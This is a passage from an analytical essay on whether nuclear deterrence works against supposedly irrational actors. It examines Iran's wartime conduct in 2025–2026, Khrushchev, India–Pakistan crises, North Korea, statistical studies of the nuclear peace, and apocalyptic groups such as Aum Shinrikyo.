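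Waltz drew a similar conclusion from more recent conduct. In "Why Iran Should Get the Bomb" (*Foreign Affairs*, 2012), he argued that Iran had "perfectly sane ayatollahs" who wanted to survive like any other leaders. Earlier that year, Iran had threatened to close the Strait of Hormuz if the European Union stopped buying its oil, but it left the strait open after the EU announced an embargo. Waltz thought Iran's leaders had feared a devastating American response.

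### Twelve days in June 2025

On 13 June 2025 Israel began bombing Iran's nuclear sites and killed several of its senior commanders and nuclear scientists. Iran fired hundreds of ballistic missiles at Israel. On 22 June American bombers attacked three nuclear sites, dropping 14 very large bombs on two of them. The next day Iran gave notice before firing missiles at Al Udeid, an American air base in Qatar, and nobody was hurt. Iran pointed out that it had fired as many missiles as the Americans had dropped bombs. Trump thanked Iran for the warning, and a ceasefire followed on 24 June. Iran's parliament had backed closing the Strait of Hormuz, but the leadership did not close it.

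With the attack on Al Udeid, Iran's leaders seem to have wanted to retaliate without provoking a larger war. The attack also suggests that they expected the United States to stop. They showed restraint mainly towards the Americans and the Gulf states. Iran fired at Israeli cities throughout, although Israel is widely believed to have nuclear weapons, so Iran's leaders evidently did not think that conventional missiles would bring a nuclear reply.

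### The war of 2026

Iran showed less restraint eight months later. Israel and the United States attacked Tehran and other cities on 28 February 2026, according to *Iran's FM says diplomacy still possible if U.S. shows seriousness* (2026), a report by the Chinese state news agency Xinhua. Trump and Netanyahu said they wanted regime change. An Israeli air strike killed Khamenei on the first day, and other strikes killed the defence minister and the head of the Revolutionary Guard.

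| | June 2025 | 28 February to 8 April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Main targets of the attack on Iran | Nuclear sites, commanders, scientists | The supreme leader and government, then also energy plants |
| What Iran struck | Israel and one American base | Israel, American bases, Gulf cities, oil and gas plants, shipping |
| Strait of Hormuz | Open | Closed to most ships |
| Length of the fighting | 12 days | 39 days |

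Iran had now closed the strait, which Waltz had praised it for not doing. The main difference was what it could lose by closing it. In 2012 that would have brought on an American attack that was not otherwise coming. By March 2026 the attack had come, and the attackers meant to remove the government. S, the value of holding back, had collapsed, so the threat that restrained Iran in 2012 now gave it little reason to hold back.

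Some of Iran's attacks were responses to particular strikes. On 18 March Israel struck Iran's largest gas field, and Iran attacked Qatar's main gas export plant the same day. On 21 March the United States bombed the nuclear site at Natanz, and Iran fired missiles towards Israel's nuclear research centre in the Negev desert. The next day, after Trump threatened Iran's power grid, Iran said it would hit the Gulf states' energy and water systems in return, and Trump postponed the strikes. A government behaves this way when it wants to limit what its enemies do to it. But not every attack fits this pattern, since Iranian drones had set fire to a Saudi refinery on 2 March, before the large raids on Iran's own oil facilities.

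It is also unclear whether one person was choosing the targets. On 7 March President Masoud Pezeshkian apologised to neighbouring countries, blamed "miscommunication in the ranks" and promised to spare them unless attacks came from their territory. The next day an Iranian strike hit a public building in Kuwait City. The president may have been covering for a deliberate policy, or the commanders may not have been obeying him.

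On 8 April, hours after Trump's threat to Iranian civilisation, Iran accepted a two-week ceasefire, which Trump later extended. In June the two governments signed a memorandum on ending the war. Mojtaba Khamenei, the dead leader's son and successor, said on 18 June that he had approved it despite reservations, according to The Straits Times' *Iran’s supreme leader says he approved deal as US lifts ports blockade* (2026). Israel National News' *Mojtaba Khamenei says he approved deal despite disagreements* (2026) reports that he first received a promise to preserve the "resistance front", Iran's network of allied armed groups. He cared about the cause, but a promise to preserve the network was enough for him to approve the deal.

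Iranian officials called the result a triumph. A deputy foreign minister, Kazem Gharibabadi, said the enemy "was defeated in all its aims", according to *Iranian officials portray peace deal as strategic victory over US and Israel* (Arab News, 2026). Governments say such things after most wars, but this claim makes sense only if survival counts as winning. *Strategic success or failure?* (The Week, 2026) also treated the regime's survival as one of the main results, alongside its crippling losses.

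Iran closed the strait again within days of the memorandum, citing Israeli strikes on Lebanon. In July the United States bombed Iran for 13 nights while Iran fired at American bases. A deadline for a final agreement passed on 17 August. By early December traffic through the strait had fallen from more than 3,600 ships a month to five or six a day, Xinhua reported from an interview with the commander of the Guard's navy. The commander said he was counting the moments until American ships came close enough to sink. On the same day the foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, said diplomacy was still possible if the Americans were serious.

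Iran's leaders have therefore accepted heavy losses to keep control of the strait, but have repeatedly stopped short of fighting to the end. Their conduct is hard to reconcile with Lewis's claim. If they saw death at the hands of infidels as a reward, they could have had it in April by refusing the ceasefire. In January, their security forces killed large numbers of protesters, which also showed how much the leaders wanted to stay in power.

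### What a bomb would change

This evidence comes from a government without nuclear weapons, so it doesn't refute Oren's version of the claim. Leaders who value Israel's destruction at 600 and the loss of half of Iran at −500 would accept a ceasefire if they had only conventional missiles, because fighting on would bring losses with almost no chance of destroying Israel. The same leaders would attack if they had nuclear weapons. Their conduct in April would have been identical to that of leaders who cared only about survival.

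The Islamic Republic has never knowingly risked its own existence to destroy Israel, which counts against Oren's version. In *Israeli Nuclear Deterrence*, published in Modern Diplomacy after the 2026 attacks, Beres argued that Iran had regarded Israel as a "one bomb state", which a single weapon could remove. He added that the danger depended on Iran's willingness to take existential risks as well as on its capabilities. Retaliation for a nuclear attack would kill Iran's rulers as well as their people and end their state, and the rulers have gone to great lengths to protect themselves and the state.

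Beres and Chain wrote in 2012 that Iran's leaders might conceivably come to prefer the apocalypse to avoiding military destruction. Israel would then need to threaten something else, probably something religious, but they gave no example. A threat against a holy place could easily backfire, because it might persuade believers that the final battle had begun.

A nuclear Iran that wanted to survive would still be dangerous. It might feel freer to attack shipping or support its allies, expecting its bombs to limit the response, as Saddam had hoped Iraqi bombs would limit Israel's. American officials worried more about this behaviour than about Iran's leaders seeking martyrdom. In July 2009 Hillary Clinton, then secretary of state, suggested extending a "defense umbrella" over the region so that a nuclear Iran could not "intimidate and dominate" its neighbours, according to the U.S. Army's *Can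 a Nuclear-Armed Iran be deterred?*.

Fear could be even more dangerous. Both attacks on Iran came while it was negotiating over its nuclear programme, and the second began by killing its leader. Malekafzali (2026), in *The Surprising Reaction Inside Iran to Its War Victory*, found the mood after the June deal less than jubilant because of recent betrayals. A government that expects another such attack cannot rely on its enemies' promises, so it has good reason to want a bomb. Once it had a few, it might authorise officers to launch them if its leadership died, as Saddam did with his chemical weapons in 1991. After Pezeshkian's apology, nobody could be confident that those officers would wait until then.

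### After Ali Khamenei

Much of the older evidence that Iran's leaders were cautious concerned people who are now dead. Grotto and Khalaji based their case partly on Ali Khamenei, who ruled for 36 years and said publicly that Islam forbade nuclear weapons. Israeli and American strikes killed about 50 officials in the 2026 war. The Week named hardliners such as Ahmad Vahidi, the new commander of the Revolutionary Guard, as prominent figures in the surviving government.

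Mojtaba Khamenei has as strong a personal motive for revenge as any living ruler. In his first public message, in March, he vowed to avenge the blood of the martyrs, but three months later he approved the memorandum. His approval is some evidence that he can put the state ahead of revenge, at least when his enemies are much stronger.

Rezaei, the commander who told Khomeini in 1988 that victory would require atomic weapons, now heads the Supreme National Security Council. In October he said Iran would not send its enriched uranium abroad. That autumn Vice President JD Vance wrote to him proposing direct talks, and Rezaei called the letter a sign of Iran's "strength and victory". According to the Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026), Rezaei's growing role has left American observers unsure who leads Iran's negotiations.

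Outsiders also know less about the nuclear programme than they used to. Iran has kept inspectors out of the bombed sites since the war of June 2025, and it still has uranium enriched to 60%, which needs little further enrichment to reach weapons grade. In November the International Atomic Energy Agency reported regular vehicle traffic at the entrance to the tunnels near Isfahan where Iran probably stores that uranium. The agency asked to see the material as soon as possible.

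## Whether new nuclear powers became more cautious

If Iran builds a bomb, its leaders may behave differently than they do now. Khrushchev told Kennedy's envoy in 1963 that nuclear weapons would make China's leaders more restrained, and Waltz expected them to restrain almost anyone. Other scholars think new nuclear powers go through a reckless period before becoming more cautious. Only ten states have built nuclear weapons, so the evidence is a few histories and some statistics based on them.

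### Khrushchev's threats and retreats

Khrushchev rose through a party whose doctrine held that great wars were inevitable and would end capitalism. In March 1954 the Soviet prime minister, Georgy Malenkov, said publicly that a nuclear war could destroy world civilisation. His rivals, including Khrushchev, used this against him when they removed him the following January. The foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, drew loud laughter at a party meeting by mocking the remark.

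Khrushchev read an article in which the physicist Igor Kurchatov warned that a large nuclear war would annihilate both sides. He later recalled that he could not sleep for several days, until he became convinced that "we could never possibly use these weapons". In November 1955 the Soviet Union tested its first true hydrogen bomb, and three months later Khrushchev told a party congress that the only options were peaceful coexistence or the most destructive war in history.

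*MAD, not Marx* (Craig and Radchenko 2018) uses Soviet archives to trace this change in Khrushchev. He still wanted communism to win, so the value he put on victory (G in the attack condition) did not change. But the harm he expected from war (C) rose sharply, because he had learned what nuclear weapons did.

Khrushchev's new fear of nuclear war did not stop him from threatening other countries. In January 1956 he asked a visiting Iranian delegation whether they would find it interesting to catch several hydrogen bombs. That November, when Britain, France and Israel invaded Egypt, Moscow hinted at a missile attack on London and Paris. The invasion failed for other reasons, but Khrushchev believed that his threat had stopped it, and he was annoyed when Egypt's president did not agree.

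In 1958 Khrushchev found out that making nuclear threats could give Mao some power to drag him into a war. China began shelling islands held by Taiwan without consulting him, and he felt obliged to warn Eisenhower that the Soviet Union would answer a nuclear attack on China in kind. The next year he broke a promise to give China a prototype bomb.

Khrushchev started the Berlin crisis himself. He told colleagues several times that the chance of a general war over the city was about 5%. Craig and Radchenko think he was never comfortable with that figure, and he backtracked almost as soon as he issued his ultimatum in November 1958. In January 1959 his deputy Mikoyan told the White House that it was not an ultimatum, and in February Khrushchev told the British prime minister that the deadline had no particular significance.

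A leader who dreads nuclear war can still have reason to start a crisis like this. Suppose Khrushchev valued driving the West out of Berlin at 20 and a war at −1,000. If carrying out the ultimatum had a 5% chance of causing war, its expected value was 0.95 × 20 − 0.05 × 1,000 = −31. If announcing it had a 40% chance of making the West give way at once and a 0.5% chance of starting a war before he could retreat, the announcement's expected value was 0.4 × 20 − 0.005 × 1,000 = 3. It could therefore be rational for him to make the threat and then drop it if the West did not give way.

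The calculation leaves out the loss of face in each retreat, which mattered a great deal to Khrushchev. He revived the Berlin ultimatum in 1961, then settled for building the Wall. He resumed nuclear testing to make up for the embarrassment, and the tests included the largest man-made explosion ever. His wish for equal status with the Americans also contributed to his decision to put missiles in Cuba.

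Khrushchev dropped these concerns within days of Kennedy announcing the blockade. On 25 October he told the Soviet leadership, "The future depends not on Cuba but on our country." Castro's letter then reached him and appalled him. On the 28th he had his acceptance of Kennedy's terms read over the radio because he feared that a delay might lead to war.

Craig and Radchenko conclude that scholars should judge the effect of nuclear weapons by what leaders do when war looks possible, rather than by their arsenals or speeches. This is a fair standard, and private records strongly support their case about Khrushchev. But his fear of nuclear war restrained him only in the last stage of a crisis. He had understood nuclear war for seven years and backed down twice over Berlin, yet he still sent missiles to Cuba.

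### Cohen's theory of fear

Waltz's theory predicts that a state becomes cautious as soon as it has the bomb. The political scientist Michael Cohen objects in *Fear and Learning in Tehran* (2016) that the Soviet Union, China and Pakistan had the bomb both when they were aggressive and when they later calmed down, and "a constant cannot explain variation".

Cohen's theory has two stages. In the first, a leader who wants to change the status quo believes that nuclear threats work. NIICE's review of his book *When Proliferation Causes Peace* attributes this belief to the availability heuristic, the habit of judging how likely something is by how easily examples come to mind. Khrushchev had a vivid but misleading example in Suez. His son recalled that Khrushchev had learned how powerful "the mere mention of nuclear-armed missiles" could be.

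The leader then pushes too far and comes to expect nuclear war within hours or days. Psychologists have found that people who have just seen frightening pictures, such as pictures of snakes, take fewer risks in later choices. The effect is strong only when people believe they have some control over the danger. Cohen thinks leaders in a nuclear crisis usually do believe this, and that the fear makes them avoid anything that might bring them that close to war again. Reading about other people's crises does not have the same effect.

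According to Cohen, Khrushchev did not feel this kind of fear over Berlin and first felt it after Kennedy's announcement on 22 October 1962. "Of course I was scared," Khrushchev said that December. Afterwards he withdrew the missiles from Cuba, put up with the Western presence in Berlin and made concessions in the talks on a nuclear test ban. Cohen gives a similar account of Mao, whose aggression on the Soviet border ended with the war scare of 1969, and of Pakistan's military ruler, Pervez Musharraf. Khrushchev came to the brink of war about four years after he first had missiles that could reach America, Mao five years after his first test, and Pakistan after about twelve years.

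The sequence fits Khrushchev better than a theory of instant caution does, but he could have learned the same lesson without fear having any lasting effect on his judgement. Before October 1962 he thought the Americans would probably tolerate a good deal. Afterwards he knew they would blockade an island and prepare to invade it, so his estimate of p rose, which would have made even a calm man more careful. The difference between the two explanations matters for successors, because leaders can pass on facts about the enemy in a briefing, but caution learned through terror may be lost when they leave office. Cohen answers that the next leader will probably have lived through the same crisis.

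### Pakistan and India from Kargil to May 2025

Pakistan could build a nuclear weapon by about 1990, and both it and India tested weapons in May 1998. The next spring India discovered that Pakistani troops had occupied mountain posts near Kargil, on the Indian side of the Line of Control, which divides the disputed territory of Kashmir. Musharraf, then head of Pakistan's army, had helped plan the operation. India retook most of the posts with infantry, artillery and aircraft, and Pakistan withdrew from the rest under American pressure. The fighting killed more than a thousand people, according to *Mistry and Ford*, an exchange about the region's stability.

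Saddam had wanted a bomb as cover for a conventional war, and Pakistan seems to have used its bomb in much the same way. In the game theorist Robert Powell's model of such conflicts, using more conventional force makes a state likelier to win the fighting but also makes the fighting likelier to become nuclear. India has much stronger conventional forces than Pakistan but cannot use them fully without raising the risk of nuclear war, so Pakistan can fight on a small scale and expect a limited reply.

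India kept its troops and aircraft on its own side of the Line of Control in 1999, but it is hard to prove why. *No paradox here?* (Bailo and Goldsmith 2021) compares two well-known accounts. Paul Kapur quotes India's army chief, who said that the government held back to win international support. Sumit Ganguly thinks that foreign opinion could not have restrained an angry public and a government facing an election, and infers that Pakistan's nuclear weapons did. He admits that he has no conclusive public statement to support this.

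In December 2001 gunmen attacked the Indian parliament. India blamed groups based in Pakistan, and the two armies faced each other at the border for ten months. In May 2002 militants killed about 30 people at an army camp near Jammu, and the Indian prime minister threatened to invade. Pakistan's president, Pervez Musharraf, responded with missile tests and nuclear threats. Cohen reports that by the end of the month Musharraf was hardly sleeping and feared nuclear war was imminent. A year later Musharraf told the *Washington Post* that he had been "two hundred percent" sure there would be no war, because the leaders of both countries knew the dangers.

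Deaths in the Kashmir insurgency, which Pakistan supported, rose from 30 in 1988 to more than 4,500 in 2001, then fell almost to the level of the late 1980s by 2012. Musharraf and the Indian prime minister, Manmohan Singh, also held secret talks that may have come close to a settlement. Both developments fit Cohen's theory, but the United States had also been pressing Musharraf to rein in the militants since the attacks of September 2001. Cohen replies that Pakistan never really gave in to that pressure, since it handed over no militants and released many of those it arrested. This weakens the explanation based on American pressure, but also Cohen's own, because if Musharraf was determined to avoid another nuclear crisis, he had good reason to keep the militants locked up.

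In the Nautilus Institute's *Escalation Dynamics Under the Nuclear Shadow*, Sood (2026) counts further crises in 2008, 2016, 2019 and 2025 and finds that India raised the intensity in the last three.

| Crisis | What set it off | What India did |
|---|---|---|
| 1999 | Pakistani troops occupy posts near Kargil | Retakes them without crossing the line |
| 2001–02 | Attacks on parliament and an army camp | Mobilises for ten months, does not attack |
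| 2008 | Gunmen kill 166 people in Mumbai | Does not use force |
| 2016 | Militants kill 19 soldiers at Uri | Sends commandos across the line |
| 2019 | A suicide bomber kills 40 police at Pulwama | Bombs a target inside undisputed Pakistan |
| 2025 | Gunmen kill 26 people near Pahalgam | Fires missiles into Pakistan's heartland, then attacks air bases |

India's 2019 air strike on Pakistan was the first by a nuclear power on the undisputed territory of another, according to *The Fragile Balance of Terror* (Narang and Sagan, 2022).

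India went further in 2025. On 7 May it struck nine sites that it described as militant bases, including some in Punjab, Pakistan's most populous province. Pakistan, which denied any part in the Pahalgam killings, shot down Indian aircraft, and both sides sent large numbers of drones across the border. On 10 May India hit several air bases, including one at Rawalpindi, where the Pakistani army has its headquarters, and Pakistan fired at Indian bases. Pakistan's defence minister denied reports that the country had called a meeting of the body that controls its nuclear weapons. A ceasefire began that evening. Two days later Narendra Modi, India's prime minister, said that India would not tolerate "nuclear blackmail".

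Neither army invaded, and the fighting lasted four days, so both governments still observed limits. But in 2025, 27 years after its tests, India took steps it had not dared to take in 1999. Cohen's theory concerns leaders who want to change the status quo, and India was mostly defending it, so India's actions do not refute the theory. They do show that one side's caution can allow the other to act more boldly, and that a government can conclude from experience that striking a nuclear state is safe.

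That lesson rests on very little evidence. Suppose that India's leaders thought a strike on Pakistan had a 2% chance of leading to nuclear war, and were as sure of this as if they had seen one of 50 strikes do so. Three strikes without a nuclear reply should have reduced their estimate only to 1 in 53, or about 1.9%. A leader who judges by the examples that come to mind would reduce it much further.

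### North Korea since 2006

North Korea tested its first nuclear weapon in October 2006. Foreign politicians and newspapers had often called its rulers mad. Narang and Sagan still worry that Kim Jong Un, who took over in 2011, might depart from means-end reasoning in a crisis. They class him as a personalist dictator, a ruler whom few institutions can restrain.

North Korea's most violent acts since its first nuclear test came in 2010. In March a torpedo, almost certainly from a North Korean submarine, sank the South Korean warship *Cheonan* and killed 46 of its crew. In November North Korean artillery shelled the island of Yeonpyeong and killed four people. The South returned fire during the shelling but did not otherwise retaliate for either attack.

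In 2017 Kim tested missiles that could reach the American mainland and what he said was a hydrogen bomb. Trump promised "fire and fury", and North Korea said it was preparing to fire four missiles into the sea near Guam, an American island with a large air base. Kim then said he would watch the Americans a little longer, and he never fired the missiles. The following year he met the South Korean president and Trump. In 2022 his government passed a law that allows first use of nuclear weapons and provides for an automatic launch if an enemy attacks the leadership. Since late 2024 his soldiers have fought for Russia against Ukraine.

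Kim Jong Un has not fired on American forces, invaded the South or used a nuclear weapon. North Korea took greater risks before it had the bomb. It seized an American intelligence ship in 1968 and shot down an American aircraft in 1969, killing 31. Its soldiers killed two Americans in the border zone in 1976, and its agents blew up a South Korean airliner in 1987, killing 115. They also tried several times to assassinate South Korean presidents. Bailo and Goldsmith list most of these incidents to show that the years after 2006 were not unusually violent.

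Nuclear weapons may not have caused the change in North Korea's behavior. Its worst attacks on Americans came decades before its first nuclear test, when it had Soviet and Chinese support and a stronger economy. But the record suggests that its rulers are not indifferent to survival. They have picked targets that were unlikely to provoke an American attack, and they dropped the threat against Guam when an attack seemed possible.

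Deterrence could still fail if the regime expected to lose power anyway. Bailo and Goldsmith note that it could credibly claim to see little difference between losing a conventional war and starting a nuclear one, because neither would leave it in power. The automatic launch law makes the same threat explicit. If Kim came to believe that an invasion or an assassination was under way, his S would collapse, as Castro's nearly did, and his conduct in calmer years would be a poor guide to what he would do. Cronin (2026), in *Why Nuclear Deterrence in Asia Is Collapsing*, also warns that nuclear-armed states are becoming more comfortable with making nuclear threats, although a government can make threats freely and still be careful about acting on them.

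### What the statistical studies find

Political scientists have used data on militarised disputes to study whether states become more cautious the longer they have nuclear weapons. Horowitz (2009), in *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons and International Conflict*, found that new nuclear states were significantly more likely to respond in kind when another state challenged them, and that other states were more likely to respond to the new nuclear states' own challenges. Both effects reversed as the states gained more years with nuclear weapons.

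This agrees with Cohen, who cites it, but it does not quite measure caution. An experienced nuclear state that lets a challenge pass may be prudent or just secure enough to ignore it. Opponents who stop standing up to such a state may have become more cautious themselves. The measure of experience also rises by one each year for the same few countries, so its effect is hard to separate from other changes over those decades, including the end of the Cold War.

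Rauchhaus (2009), in *Evaluating the Nuclear Peace Hypothesis*, compared pairs of countries. When only one of the two had nuclear weapons, disputes and wars were more likely. When both did, the odds of war dropped sharply, but the pair took more risks in smaller disputes. Scholars call this pattern the stability–instability paradox. Two states that are confident neither will start a nuclear war may feel freer to fight a limited one.

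Bell and Miller (2015), in *Questioning the Effect of Nuclear Weapons on Conflict*, reexamined the question with different methods. The earlier work implied that two nuclear states were some 2.7 million times less likely to fight a war than other pairs. Bell and Miller found no significant reduction and traced the figure to a computational error. A rough calculation suggests that no method could have justified it. Bailo and Goldsmith's data, which run from 1954 to 2010, contain 1,115 years of relations between pairs of nuclear states, during which there was one war, at Kargil. If ordinary pairs went to war once in 5,000 years, one would expect about 0.2 wars in that time, so even a complete absence of war would not show that nuclear weapons made war less likely.

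Bell and Miller found more low-level conflict, though not more war, when only one side had nuclear weapons. They thought this was because nuclear states acquire wider interests and so get into more disputes, rather than because they rely on the weapons for protection while attacking stronger states. But Suh (2023), in *Does the Bomb Really Embolden?*, reanalysed their data and found that the increase in low-level conflict was not robust. It depended on including every pair of countries and treating them all as comparable. The deterrent effect was more robust.

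Bailo and Goldsmith score each pair's yearly conflict from 0 to 6, based on the force used and the number of deaths. The following averages show how much the pairs differ.

| Pair | Number of pairs | Years of data | Average conflict score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither state nuclear | 13,813 | 513,622 | 0.01 |
| One state nuclear | 1,627 | 51,484 | 0.04 |
| Both states nuclear | 44 | 1,115 | 0.25 |

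In the table, nuclear pairs have 25 times as much conflict as pairs without the bomb, but nuclear weapons don't necessarily explain the difference. Most pairs without the bomb are like Tanzania and Turkey, which have nothing to fight about, and 25 of the 44 nuclear pairs never clashed either. India and Pakistan averaged 3.54, while Britain and France scored zero.

Bailo and Goldsmith therefore estimated how particular rivals would have behaved without the bomb, using a technique called synthetic control. They compared India and Pakistan with a weighted mixture of non-nuclear rival pairs, choosing the weights so that the mixture matched the real pair before 1990. Egypt and Israel made up 57% of the mixture, and Greece and Turkey 32%. After 1990, conflict between India and Pakistan jumped, while the mixture hardly changed. Using the same method, they found no increase for China and India after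 1988, or for North Korea and the United States after 2006.

The technique has weaknesses. The North Korean comparison covers only four years after the first test, and its death toll excludes the *Cheonan*'s 46 dead because they were South Korean. The score also treats every conflict with more than a thousand deaths alike, so Kargil rates as high as the war of 1971, which was far bloodier and cost Pakistan its eastern half. The score jumped after 1990 because India and Pakistan fought more often, but they have not fought another war on the scale of 1971.

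Two newer studies support the idea that nuclear rivals move their conflicts to a lower level. *Nuclear Stability and Conventional Conflict* (Trager 2024) models two nuclear-armed states, either of which may have an incentive to strike first. In the model, such an incentive makes conventional war much less likely, which implies that rivals with no reason to strike first are freer to fight conventionally. *Shadow Wars in the Shadow of the Bomb* (Atwell and Logan 2026) adds a measure of indirect conflict and finds that pairs of nuclear states were significantly more likely to engage in it. Earlier studies that counted only direct clashes would have missed conflicts such as Pakistan's support for militants in Kashmir, and could have mistaken a change of method for restraint.

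### The danger of learning by crisis

All these studies rest on a handful of rivalries, and new statistical methods cannot add more. Higgins makes this point in *Survivability not superiority* about research on who wins nuclear crises, where small decisions about how to code a case change the conclusions. Historical research does not easily solve this problem either. Gavin (2020) observes in *How Dangerous?* that scholars with millions of documents still disagree about what caused the First World War, and that explaining why a thermonuclear war has never happened is harder.

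The leaders who got the bomb are also an unusual group. Narang and Sagan describe a "personalist paradox" in which dictators without domestic constraints are more likely to want nuclear weapons but less likely to succeed, because they weaken the institutions that would have to build them. Saddam and Qaddafi both tried and failed. The record of cautious nuclear powers therefore comes mostly from states with working bureaucracies, and it contains little evidence about the personalist dictators who worry people most. North Korea is the main exception, and its behavior so far has been fairly reassuring.

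An even more serious problem is that every crisis that taught a leader caution ended without nuclear war. Suppose that each new nuclear power needs one such crisis, and that each crisis carries the 5% risk that Khrushchev assigned to Berlin. The chance that at least one of four crises ends in nuclear war is 1 − 0.95⁴, or about 19%. If three or four crises end peacefully, the theory looks well supported, even though each carried that risk. Cohen argues in *Fear and loathing*, an article on Khrushchev and Mao, that the dangers of this early period are real but smaller than people usually assume. That may be true of any single country, but the combined risk could still be serious if several countries go through it.

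Sobek, Foster and Robison (2012), in *Conventional Wisdom?*, studied nuclear programmes and armed conflict from 1945 to 2001. In their summary for the Rising Powers Initiative, they report that a state's risk of being attacked grows as it gets closer to having a nuclear weapon, then falls sharply once it has one, though not below the risk for states that never tried. A government that has just acquired the bomb therefore has recent reasons to fear its enemies.

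Cohen applied his theory to Iran in 2016, advising the United States not to attack or threaten a nuclear-armed Iran but to let its leaders frighten themselves in a crisis of their own making. The advice follows from the condition about control, since Cohen thought that leaders who expected their enemies to overthrow them would be the most likely to use nuclear weapons. After the war of 2026, Iranian leaders who built a bomb would be less confident that backing down would save them than Khrushchev, Mao or Musharraf were.

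## Apocalyptic groups: Aum Shinrikyo, al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

Every government that has built nuclear weapons has had a country to lose. Some armed groups have no country, and a few have believed that the existing world was about to end and that they should help to end it. Most people who expect the end of the world wait for it and are no harder to deter than anyone else, but an apocalyptic group is dangerous when its members think they should help bring it about.

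An apocalyptic group can meet some of the five assumptions behind deterrence. Its preferences can be consistent, and a leader whose followers think he is holy may control them better than most governments control their armies. The group is most likely to violate the assumption of limited aims, because it may consider saving or cleansing the world worth any sacrifice. If it relies on prophecy, it will probably also misjudge its enemies. It is harder to tell from a group's beliefs whether it values anything an enemy can threaten, but the best-documented case, the Japanese religious movement Aum Shinrikyo, suggests that it may.

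### How Aum Shinrikyo turned to killing

Shoko Asahara, a partially blind yoga teacher, founded Aum Shinrikyo in Tokyo in 1984 with fifteen followers. He taught that materialism was filling the world with bad karma and would bring catastrophe by the end of the century. At first he thought Aum could prevent the catastrophe peacefully if 30,000 people became enlightened. According to Fair Observer, the group once had as many as 10,000 adherents, but only a few hundred renounced ordinary life to train in its communes.

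In the autumn of 1988 a follower died during ascetic exercises. The leaders hid the death, partly because a scandal would have threatened Aum's standing as a religious organisation. When another member, Shuji Taguchi, decided to reveal it, Asahara had him killed. In November 1989 Aum members murdered Tsutsumi Sakamoto, a lawyer who represented the families of followers, along with his wife and infant son.

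Asahara justified these murders with a doctrine he called *poa*, a word from Tibetan Buddhism for guiding a dead person's spirit to a better rebirth. In Aum it came to mean that an enlightened teacher could save people by killing them before they committed worse sins. Tomomasa Nakagawa, a doctor, said he had felt elated when Asahara chose him to help kill the lawyer. Followers who believed this doctrine did not see other people's deaths as a reason to hold back.

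In February 1990 Asahara and his followers stood for parliament and all lost badly, which he blamed on a conspiracy. That spring he told a gathering on the island of Ishigaki that the apocalypse was now inevitable and only those who followed his teaching would survive. The World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Aum Shinrikyō Timeline* dates Aum's first attempts to make biological weapons to the same months. Aum released a biological agent in Tokyo to punish the voters, but the attack failed, as did others in 1993. Asahara meanwhile kept moving up the date of the final war, from 1999 to 1997 and then to 1995.

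### The attacks of 1994 and 1995

Aum released the nerve agent sarin in a residential district of Matsumoto on 27 June 1994. Japan's Public Security Intelligence Agency, in *25 Years After the Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, counts 8 dead and 140 injured. Asahara wanted to kill a judge who was hearing a civil suit involving Aum, according to WWRN's *Breakdown of district court ruling on Aum guru Asahara*. The police at first suspected a local resident.

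From January 1995, newspapers and broadcasters linked Aum to crimes and reported on the investigations. Japan's Ministry of Justice, in *Tokyo Subway Sarin Gas Attacks*, attributes the next attack to the leaders' fear of a raid. Asahara discussed the plan with senior followers in a limousine on 18 March. On 20 March, Aum members released sarin on five subway trains that passed through the government district, killing 13 people and injuring more than 5,800. Police still raided Aum's buildings two days later.

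Both attacks therefore had a practical purpose that an ordinary criminal gang would understand. Under the attack condition, a raid could have triggered the second attack. Suppose that Asahara valued an attack on the outside world at 10 and the destruction of Aum by the police at −100.

- While he thought there was only a 5% chance that the police would trace an attack to Aum, attacking was worth 10 − 5 = 5. He had reason to attack.
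- If he had put the chance at 50%, attacking would have been worth 10 − 50 = −40, and he would have done better to hold back.
- Once he thought a raid was certain, holding back was worth −100. If an attack had a 20% chance of stopping the raid, it was worth 10 − 80 = −70, so he had reason to attack again.

On these figures, the police could have deterred Aum while it thought it might escape them, but the threat of a raid it could see coming provoked it to attack. Aum had weapons ready, two days' warning, and no reason to think that surrender would save it. China's leaders in 1969 and Castro in 1962 had also come to expect an attack whatever they did.

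The practical motives do not explain everything Aum did. Nobody was about to raid it when it carried out its 1990 and 1993 attacks, which might have killed thousands of people for no purpose except punishment if they had worked. But Aum's leaders tried to avoid punishment themselves. They denied involvement in every crime. *Key cultist sentenced to die for role in two sarin attacks* (Japan Times, 2000) reports that one of the subway attackers hid from the police for 18 months. At his trial, Asahara blamed his disciples.

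Asahara wanted a war that his followers would survive, and in June 1994 he set up a government in waiting with himself as "sacred ruler". Aum therefore had something that a state could threaten, but it clearly did not fit the assumptions that an adversary has limited aims and perceives its situation accurately. After the arrests, 80% to 90% of the members left. Prosecutors indicted 192 people, and in 2018 Japan executed Asahara and twelve others.

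### What officials concluded from Tokyo

Before 1995, specialists on terrorism generally thought that terrorists used violence to make a political point and avoided killing too many people because that would lose them support. The Irish Republican Army, for example, often telephoned warnings about its bombs. *Globally Aum* (Reader, 2012) traces how Aum Shinrikyo's 1995 attack in Tokyo changed the specialists' minds. American officials came to expect religious groups to carry out indiscriminate attacks with chemical and biological weapons, and the government spent billions of dollars preparing for them between 1998 and 2001. One weapons specialist thought that religious fanatics had no rational restraints.

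A few scholars objected at the time that one attack did not establish a trend. The hijackers of 11 September 2001 then killed far more people than Aum had, using ordinary aircraft. Reader thinks the officials were wrong about the weapons but partly right about the motives, because al-Qaeda, like Aum, considered none of its victims "innocent".

This resemblance matters less for deterrence than it seems to. Someone who thinks every victim is guilty has no moral reason to spare them, but may still have selfish or political reasons. Although the hijackers of 2001 died in their attacks and Aum's attackers fled, al-Qaeda had more limited aims than Aum.

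### Al-Qaeda and the Islamic State

In 1996 Osama bin Laden, al-Qaeda's leader, declared war on the Americans "occupying the land of the two holy places", meaning Saudi Arabia. He wanted them to leave the Muslim world and stop supporting its rulers. These demands were enormous, but a government could conceivably meet some of them. His organisation recruited people who were willing to die, while he hid from the Americans for almost ten years after the attacks of 2001. In an interview in November 2001 he claimed to have nuclear and chemical weapons "as deterrent". He almost certainly had no nuclear weapon, but he evidently thought deterrence was useful.

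The Islamic State, which grew out of al-Qaeda's branch in Iraq, spoke much more about the end of the world. It named its magazine after Dabiq, a small Syrian town where, according to a prophecy, Muslims would defeat the armies of "Rome" shortly before the end. In November 2014 one of its killers stood over the severed head of an American hostage and said the group was eagerly waiting for the rest of the American armies to arrive at Dabiq. If he meant what he said, the prospect of an invasion would have been an inducement to the group, as Bernard Lewis thought the prospect of retaliation would be to Iran's leaders.

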